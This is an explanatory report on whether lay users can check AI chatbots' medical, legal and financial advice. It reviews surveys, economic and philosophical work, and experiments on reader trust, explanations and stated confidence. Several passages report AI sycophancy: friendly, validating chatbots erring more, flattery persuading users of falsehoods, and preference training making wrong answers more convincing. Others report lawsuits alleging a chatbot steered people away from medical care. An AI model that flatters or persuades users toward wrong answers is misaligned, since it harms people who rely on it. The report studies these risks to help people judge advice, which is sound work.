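# What people without expert training can check in AI medical, legal and financial advice

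## Why is professional advice hard for a client to check?

AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. About half of US adults used them in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Many people ask them about matters they might otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or a financial adviser. Most of these people are lay users, meaning they have no professional training in the field they are asking about, and they cannot judge the answer as a professional would. They can still check it, which means taking any step to find out whether it is right before they act on it. For example, they can question the chatbot further, open the web pages it cites, or show one part of the answer to a pharmacist.

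### Who asks

The use of AI for advice is best measured in health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to try to find out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked a different question and got a similar figure: 32% of adults had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. The share of adults who consult chatbots about health at least once a month rose from 17% in a 2024 KFF survey to 29% in a later one, cited in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova,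 2026).

Fewer figures are available for law. In *A survey of lay people's willingness to generate legal advice* (Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024), few respondents had used a language model in place of a lawyer. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people in the UK, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot about it. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online survey panel, so the share among the general public may be lower. Only 6% of these chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, though chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

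Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that 18% of the Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance of some kind, so roughly 13% or 14% of all adults had used AI for it. The figures come from a Gallup poll of 5,075 people in March and April 2026, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026). Verasight asked a looser question and got a larger number. Its *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) reports that 25% have ever used AI for their finances, and 9% have made a saving, budgeting or spending decision based on what they learned.

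A person can find an answer helpful without knowing whether it is correct, and with professional advice they may never find out. In the Pew survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health information called it at least somewhat helpful. But in KFF's 2024 poll, half of the people who used AI were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them.

### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

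Economists call services of this kind credence goods, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), because buyers cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. The term extended an older classification, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* illustrates with petrol, clothes and wine. Buyers already know what petrol is, can inspect clothes before paying, and can judge wine by drinking it. A diagnosis is harder to judge because a good result doesn't show that the treatment was needed. Winand Emons notes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, and that a patient functions just as well after losing a healthy appendix. A bad result doesn't prove that the advice was bad either, since a wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up can start to hurt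 later.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a physician's relative. This is the difference one would expect if surgeons recommend fewer needless operations to patients who can recognize them. Physicians' families may also differ from other patients in more than medical knowledge, which could explain some of the difference.

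Most of this literature is about fraud, in which an expert sells too little treatment or too much, or charges for work that nobody did. The proposed remedies are meant to address fraud. A customer who asks the mechanic for the replaced part can verify that the mechanic replaced it, and a warranty makes the seller pay if the repair was insufficient. Neither works well for a chatbot, because the user already sees everything the chatbot delivered, and the company behind it does not perform the operation that the chatbot recommends. The user is worried about plain error. A client who cannot detect a dishonest adviser cannot detect an honest but mistaken one either, but the economic model is less useful for studying error because Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave aside differences in experts' ability to diagnose.

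### What a novice can know about an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice, such as a client, can have good reason to believe one expert over another when the two contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject that he would rely on and cannot become an expert in time. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of further experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

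An expert's arguments give a novice limited help in judging the advice. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot determine whether it is true, and exoteric if he can. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and the novice also has trouble judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. He may learn something indirectly from a debate, since an expert who rebuts every point probably knows more than an opponent who rebuts none. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them too. A chatbot can do the same on nearly any subject, and in an ordinary conversation no rival is present to rebut it, so the lay user has only the exoteric statements to check.

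Agreement is worth something only under a condition, which Goldman derives from probability theory. Let H be a claim that two advisers, X and Y, both believe. The strength of their joint testimony is the probability that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. That ratio splits into two factors:

(P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)) × (P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false))

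Suppose Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right. The second factor is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. This holds however reliable Y is and however many others like Y agree. Another chatbot's agreement is therefore evidence only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the first chatbot were wrong.

Professional credentials hardly carry over to chatbots. A patient can infer from a medical degree that other doctors examined the holder and found them competent, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such credential. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot is "just not the sort of thing which could be an authority", because it has a model of how people talk but not of the world. That argument relies on systems from 2023 and 2024. In one of its examples, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that it had found certain cases in legal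 databases, which it could not access. Some chatbots can now search the web, so the example is dated, and the general claim is more doubtful than it was.

Interests are easier for a novice to find out about, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A chatbot's user can learn how its maker earns money, but this helps little in judging whether a particular answer is wrong. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, is a more direct concern. JUSTICE notes evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more prone to mistakes. One person in its study had asked a chatbot whether it agreed with their own assessment of a possible medical negligence claim.

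Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Goldman extends this to repairs and cures, since a novice can watch the treated car or patient recover. But as with Emons's brake shoes, recovery shows only that the treatment didn't fail, not that it was necessary. A user's own good experiences with a chatbot have the same weakness. Magnus adds another problem, which has held up better than the argument about authority. He notes that chatbots are "moving targets". ChatGPT's record isn't evidence about Gemini, engineers may change a model between conversations, and accuracy varies with the topic and even the wording of the question.

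Published tests avoid part of this problem, because experts mark the answers and nobody has to wait for an outcome. A lay user can learn from them how often a particular model was right on a given kind of question at a given date. But Goldman's novice is choosing between two people, whereas a chatbot user usually has one adviser and wants to know whether a specific answer is right. A test score gives only a starting estimate, such as nine right answers in ten, and the user has to examine the answer itself to improve on it.

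### The five parts of an answer

Suppose a tenant in England asks a chatbot about a £1,000 deposit. The chatbot replies that the landlord never placed the money in a protection scheme. Under the Housing Act 2004, it continues, a landlord who fails to do so owes the tenant one to three times the deposit, so the tenant can claim £1,000 to £3,000. It adds that the landlord seems to have made an honest mistake, so a court would probably award a sum near the lower end, and a letter would be a better first step than a lawsuit.

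This reply contains the facts of the case, a general rule, the source of the rule, some arithmetic, and a judgement that applies the rule to the case. Medical and financial answers often have the same parts. For a child's medicine, the facts include the child's weight, the rule is a dose per kilogram, the source is the leaflet in the box, the arithmetic is multiplying the dose by the weight, and the judgement is whether this child should have the medicine at all.

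Arithmetic needs no professional training once the formula is known. Looking up the source takes patience more than expertise, although a lay reader may not notice that a later law has changed the text. The rule itself is hard to check mostly because the answer may leave something out. The tenant can understand a sentence about deposits but has no way to tell that it omits an exception. The tenant also knows better than any lawyer whether the facts are true, but may not know which of them matter. In an Oxford trial of chatbots with members of the public, people often left out details that the chatbot needed.

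The judgement, the step from evidence to conclusion, usually does need expertise. Goldman's novice cannot assess it, and often there is nowhere to look it up. A tenant, for example, would have trouble finding out what a court would "probably" award, which a lawyer knows from having seen many such cases.

A user who checks only one part of an answer can find errors only in that part. If only a tenth of a chatbot's wrong answers contain arithmetic errors, a user who redoes every sum correctly will still miss the other nine-tenths.

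### What a check is worth

Two numbers measure how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers it flags. The catch rate means little on its own. Someone who distrusts six answers in ten at random will catch 60% of the errors, but they will also distrust 60% of the right answers, so they will have learned nothing about which answers are wrong.

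If a model is wrong 10% of the time, 100 of its 1,000 answers will be wrong. A check that catches 60% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 20% of right ones would flag 60 of those 100 wrong answers and 180 of the 900 right ones. That means 25% of the 240 flagged answers would be wrong, as would 40, or about 5%, of the 760 unflagged answers. The table repeats the calculation for a model that is wrong 2% of the time. Both error rates are invented for illustration.

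| Out of 1,000 answers | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 196 of 980 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 25% | 5.8% |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 5.3% | 1.0% |

In both columns, a wrong answer is three times as likely to be flagged as a right one, so a flag triples the odds that an answer is wrong. This is the same kind of ratio as Goldman's. Because the better model is rarely wrong, its flagged answers are still right about 94% of the time. They are barely more likely to be wrong than answers from the worse model that passed the check.

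In practice, the better model may also be harder to check. If its makers removed the blatant errors first, the remaining errors will be the ones lay users are least likely to notice, and the catch rate will fall below 60%. Checking also helps only the people who do it. In KFF's 2026 poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

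### Mistakes in both directions

Users make a mistake when they accept a wrong answer (overreliance) or reject a right one (underreliance). Checks reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. With the worse model in the table, a user who accepts everything makes 100 mistakes. A user who rejects every flagged answer accepts only 40 wrong ones but rejects 180 right ones, making 220 mistakes. Rejecting flagged answers is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With the better model, it must do more than sixteen times as much harm.

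Tanatarova describes two lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026. In one, a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism alleges that he almost died because ChatGPT steered him away from medical care. In the other, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, alleges that the chatbot gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. These are allegations, and lawsuits cannot show how common such cases are, but they show how large a single loss could be.

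Underreliance leaves fewer records, because people don't sue over good advice they ignored. The harm depends on what the user does next. If a check only prompts someone to ask a nearby pharmacist, a false alarm takes a few minutes, and the check may be worth running even if it raises many. For others, the alternative to the chatbot is expensive or unavailable. KFF found that 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment. Among those with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited the cost. The legal questions that people shared with JUSTICE were mostly of kinds that legal aid does not cover. If people without an affordable or available alternative reject a correct answer, they may not get another.

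## Can people tell good advice from bad by reading it?

The easiest way to check an AI answer is to read it and decide whether it seems right, and nearly every chatbot user does this. To test how well it works, researchers need answers that experts have already marked for accuracy and lay readers who have only the text to go on. Few studies have both. Several of the best-known studies measure whether people would rather follow AI advice or a professional's, which is weak evidence of whether they can find a mistake.

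### Medical answers that doctors had marked

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in the journal NEJM AI, comes closest to a direct test. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and generated a second answer to each one with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians marked the accuracy of the AI answers as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on those marks, 56% of the answers were rated high accuracy and 44% low.

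The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 AI answers of each grade and 30 doctors' answers. In the second experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

| Lay readers' ratings | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
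| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers gave slightly higher ratings on every measure to AI answers that physicians had graded as high-accuracy than to those graded as low-accuracy, so they may have noticed some difference in quality. But they called only 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. The differences in their willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance.

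An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" with three marks of "maybe" and one of "yes", so some of these answers may have contained nothing that a physician would call wrong. The physicians also knew that they were rating AI answers. Six other physicians, who did not know which answers came from AI, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. The readers may therefore have missed fewer real errors than the 87% suggests.

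The doctors' low ratings also need careful interpretation. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors on such forums usually write as volunteers and may not give their most thorough answer. Many of their replies are terse or full of typing errors. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", and someone who read only that answer would find nothing in it to object to.

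### Recognising the author is a different skill

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people. ChatGPT-4o and three UK lawyers answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first experiment, 100 people rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who didn't know the source gave the AI's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group of 78 people also rated the AI's advice higher, but by less (7.08 against 6.82). When people knew the source, the preference disappeared (7.42 against 7.30), mostly because the lawyers' ratings rose.

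In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each text. They did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one text by a lawyer and one by the AI, a reader would rate the lawyer's text as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time. Readers of the HealthTap answers did about as well as guessing, naming the right source 50% to 53% of the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

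Neither legal finding shows whether people can spot bad advice, because Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the answers were accurate. People might have been right to prefer ChatGPT.

Anyone who has read enough chatbot answers can recognise one from habits that run through the whole text, such as how it opens or hedges, without knowing any law. But an error lies in a particular claim, and the wording around it may be the same as if the claim were true. One of the 18 questions came from a homeowner whose council had refused permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT cited two Acts of Parliament and advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader could tell which answer came from ChatGPT and which from the lawyer, and still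 not know whether the fence could stay. Recognising the author is even less useful to someone using a chatbot, who already knows that a machine wrote the answer.

People can also agree on which answer they prefer but disagree on which answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, three evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level nearly always preferred the physicians' answers to ChatGPT's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 on which answers they preferred, but only 0.49 on which answers contained factual errors.

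### Did satisfaction follow the quality of financial advice?

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of advice by what it led people to choose. In late 2024, the researchers recruited 64 people at a university, of whom 60 gave usable data. Each played an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted steady dividends. An adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, asked about their preferences and then discussed four stocks with them. The participants ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a score of 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

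Every participant tried two versions of the adviser. One group compared a version that used the results of the interview with one that ignored them. The other group compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one.

| Adviser | Match with expert ranking | Emotional trust (1 to 7) | Satisfaction (1 to 7) | Willing to use (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not personalised | 0.11 | 5.10 | 5.35 | 5.31 |
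| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.24 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.15 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.04 | 5.27 | 4.89 |

Personalised advice raised the match to 0.48 when the interview had captured most of the investor's preferences. When the interview had failed, the match fell to −0.23, so the adviser was steering people towards unsuitable stocks. Yet participants' trust and satisfaction differed little between advisers, and they rated the personalised adviser significantly higher on only one of seven questions, whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed.

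The comparison of personalities is more worrying but less certain. People were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although it guided them worse. It used more positive language and tended to leave out serious drawbacks that the conscientious one mentioned. But only 31 people took part, each ranking four stocks, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.26 could be partly luck. The study is better evidence that satisfaction did not rise with the quality of the advice than that it fell as quality rose.

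*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment in which participants changed their portfolios substantially after a single recommendation from a general-purpose AI. The changes mostly altered how much risk they took and did not reliably improve their returns for that risk.

### What readers go by instead

A feature of a text is evidence of accuracy only if it is more common when the answer is right. Fluency may pass this test among human writers, because someone who writes clearly about deposit law has probably studied it. A language model writes orderly prose on almost any subject, including those it gets wrong, so its fluency is weak evidence of accuracy. Relevance may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that answers that seemed more relevant were no more likely to be correct. Experts can also be misled. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*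 (2025) reports that when AI models sat a Polish legal exam, their written judgments at first looked legally valid even to the jury. On closer reading, none was at once consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions.

Length also affects how people judge advice. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' and that people often judge them more complete. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right from wrong. But length can't account for all of the preference for AI. The HealthTap answers were similar in length whoever wrote them, and ChatGPT's legal answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170.

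The evidence on whether readers prefer technical wording is mixed. They preferred ChatGPT's legal advice to lawyers', although it was harder to read by a standard readability index. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken complexity for quality, but did not test this. In medicine, readers preferred the clearer answers. They rated their understanding of GPT-3's answers at about 4.5 out of 5, and of doctors' answers at 3.97. Clarity is also a poor guide to quality if an accurate answer has to include complications.

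Warmth has little to do with accuracy, but it affects which advice people accept. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes Reddit users who acted on AI legal advice because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them.

The best evidence that style itself affects how people judge advice comes from an experiment in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026). It presented advice on eight financial decisions in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online community, keeping the recommendation, facts, figures and reasoning the same. The 285 US adults in the study preferred the planner's style, even when no label named the source. However, style, source label and type of decision together explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in their ratings of quality, trust and willingness to rely on the advice.

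Laypeople have similar trouble with advice from humans. In *Law at Your Fingertips* (2026), most laypeople interviewed about legal videos on Chinese platforms said they had never noticed any problem with the quality of the information. General warnings do not seem to help much. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton thesis with more than 900 participants, found that warning messages did not significantly reduce trust in a chatbot's legal advice. Even if a warning did reduce trust, putting it on every answer would reduce trust in right answers as well as wrong ones.

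### Newer models, and readers who did notice errors

The three main studies tested old models, and later ones make fewer blatant mistakes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 30 patients' questions from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT best for accuracy, completeness and low potential for harm. Ten lay readers rated all three about equally well. Lay readers found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when those were more accurate. Ten readers are too few to support firm conclusions, and they had little to catch, since the physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings.

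Planting errors in answers gives a clearer measure of whether readers can spot bad ones. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 working professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 general reasoning questions. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could find the error without specialist knowledge. Readers caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 31% in long ones and 25% in short ones. They also rejected 19% to 29% of the right answers. When answers were short, readers rejected right ones slightly more often than wrong ones, which makes the check worthless there, although all these estimates are rough because the study had so few people.

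Lay readers did much better in the survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In August 2025, 115 people judged 15 AI-written replies about five health complaints, such as chest pain and a child's fever. Between 42% and 77% of them called each of the five wrong replies inaccurate, and between 4% and 30% said the same of each right one. The averages were 58% and 14%, so a reader calling a reply inaccurate raised the odds that it was wrong about fourfold. Tone seems to have mattered little, because readers generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

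This is the strongest evidence that people can spot bad advice by reading it, but the test was easier than real use. Some errors were crude, such as the one that most people caught, which told a user to ignore heartburn because it "is never dangerous". Fewer readers caught a subtler error, which attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration; 42% called that reply inaccurate and 36% accurate. The researchers decided which replies were accurate without a clinician. They also showed the replies in a fixed order. If the numbering follows that order, each wrong reply came between two right ones about the same complaint, and readers could have noticed the contradiction. Someone with a single answer from a chatbot can't make that comparison.

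Practice alone may not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions on science, logic and probability with an AI that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. An AI told to argue for a falsehood is harder to resist than one that has made an ordinary mistake. But the participants without feedback were in much the same position as a buyer of a credence good, and five conversations did not teach them which AI to believe. Across the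 experiments, the AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if participants had been very confident of their own answer beforehand.

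## Do the AI's reasons and stated confidence help people catch its errors?

A user who can't judge an answer by reading it can ask the chatbot for its reasons, or ask how sure it is. Either request could expose an error if wrong answers come with weaker reasons or lower confidence than right ones. If they don't, the reply will only make the user more confident in the answer.

### What explanations and sources change

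Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 US adults in August 2024. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right on four of them. The researchers drew the questions from a pool of twelve, which they had picked because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got each one right. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Some of Theta's answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they got no feedback.

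ChatGPT-4o wrote the explanations. When an answer was wrong, the researchers asked it why that answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph in the same form as its explanations for right answers. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence when the AI was right (1 to 7) | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) |
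| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. People caught 21.8% of wrong answers when Theta gave only an answer, and 17.2% when it also gave an explanation. Without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answer sounded more plausible. Sources reversed this, but the difference was small. People who saw links but no explanation rejected 31.8% of wrong answers and 26.6% of right ones.

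Sources also made people more confident. On questions that Theta got wrong, participants' confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 with a bare answer to 5.43 with links, although about two-thirds of those final answers were still wrong. Of the 308, 189 never opened a link, so many people gained this confidence without reading anything. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may exist because more careful people opened links. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is the best case for this check. Another 29 people wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no sources, which in this experiment meant rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones.

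Theta was wrong half the time, which is much worse than a good chatbot. If people agreed at the same rates with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would reach the right answer 63% of the time when shown only its answers, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would help overall, but only by persuading people to accept answers that were usually right. Someone who accepted every answer would do better, being right 90% of the time.

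Theta's users could not ask it anything, but in an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people questioned ChatGPT-4o. Each participant answered three questions, then went through them again using follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation or how confident it was. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so they became more confident much more often than they corrected a wrong answer. The study was too small to show that such requests never work, but it is the closest of these tests to what a user would actually do.

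### Reasons that a reader can test

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People got the question right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. But they still agreed with about 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, only slightly less than the roughly 73% they agreed with when there was no explanation. The contradictions arose by accident and on only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

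To catch an error in an explanation, a reader needs something to compare it with, such as another sentence, a sum they can redo or a fact they already know. Anyone can divide 213 by 430, but if the explanation had given Brazil 300 million people, it would have been consistent, and a reader who didn't know the real figure would have had no reason to object. The tenant with the £1,000 deposit could likewise redo the sum and still not notice that the chatbot had misstated the multiple in the Housing Act. A reader can miss a false premise about a drug in the same way. Asking for more detail gives the reader more sentences to compare, but in medicine and law many of them will be claims that Goldman would call esoteric.

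An explanation is an argument for the answer, not a record of how the model reached it. ChatGPT wrote one for whichever answer the researchers named. Nine of the 16 people who questioned ChatGPT took its explanations, to some extent, as a record of how it reached its answers.

### Which explanations helped

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. In the study, 125 high-school graduates each judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered each of eight maths, physics and chemistry problems. The problems came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and the model had answered half of them correctly. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

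One group saw only the answers. A second saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. The other two groups saw explanations written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek V3. One of these groups read arguments for the answer, and the other read arguments both for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Judgements that were correct |
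| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 60.4% |

People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers shown without an argument, 58.0% of those shown with an argument in favour and 46.9% of those shown with arguments on both sides. Arguments on both sides may have helped by giving readers a disagreement to weigh, as a debate between experts does for Goldman's novice. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two-sided arguments and no argument is roughly seven answers and could easily be due to chance.

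The results are also more favorable to explanations than the paper's title suggests. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest for bare answers (47.3%) and lowest for two-sided explanations (40.9%), with the other kinds of explanation in between. An argument for the answer led people to accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern.

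Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning trace, even though a different model had written the argument after the answer was given. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

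A score for explanations has to avoid rewarding people who accept everything. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called error verifiability, which deals with this by sorting answers into four groups:

- right answers that a rater judged correctly without an explanation
- right answers that a rater misjudged without one
- wrong answers that a rater judged correctly without one
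- wrong answers that a rater misjudged without one

Error verifiability is the average, with each group counted equally, of the share of answers that raters judge correctly after seeing the explanation. Someone who accepts every answer scores 1 in the first two groups and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing would give. A score of 1 means that raters judge every answer correctly.

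In one study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference, about four judgements out of 152, is too small to show that explanations did harm, but there was no sign that they helped. The students had passed a maths test to take part and could often work out the answer themselves, which most people asking about a prescription can't do.

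The rest of the paper's evidence comes from AI models used in place of human raters, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the students'. Among seven models tested, the more accurate ones tended to score lower on error verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes wrong answers more convincing. Before this training, explanations from one small model, Tulu 3.1, helped the AI raters catch 72% of the wrong grade-school maths answers they had missed without an explanation. After it, they caught only 60%. More accurate models may also make their remaining mistakes on harder questions, which would be difficult to check however the model explained its answers.

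Changing the style of an explanation did little. Rewriting it in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language brought no consistent improvement, and all three made errors in grade-school maths harder to recognise. Two other kinds of rewriting did help:

- **Comparison with other attempts.** A model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same question and noted where they disagreed. This raised error verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 in maths but did not work reliably for factual questions.
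- **Outside fact-checking.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each factual claim, and the rewritten explanation marked the doubtful ones. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

Both methods add information that was missing from the original explanation. Zhu and colleagues think results differ between subjects because readers can spot inconsistencies in a calculation from the text alone, but need outside information to test a factual claim. If so, a user gains little by asking a chatbot to explain a legal rule more clearly. Asking for the strongest case against the answer is more promising, but the evidence for it is limited.

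### What "90% sure" is worth

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Phrases like "I'm not sure" have no such fixed meaning, and research on verbal probabilities has found that people interpret them in widely different ways.

Even a well-calibrated model's stated confidence may not help people find its errors. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer. That figure is accurate on average, but users can't use it to tell which answers are wrong. They could if the model's confidence were lower when it was wrong, a property called discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To get errors down to 5% by discarding its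 less confident answers, it would have to discard more than half of its right ones.
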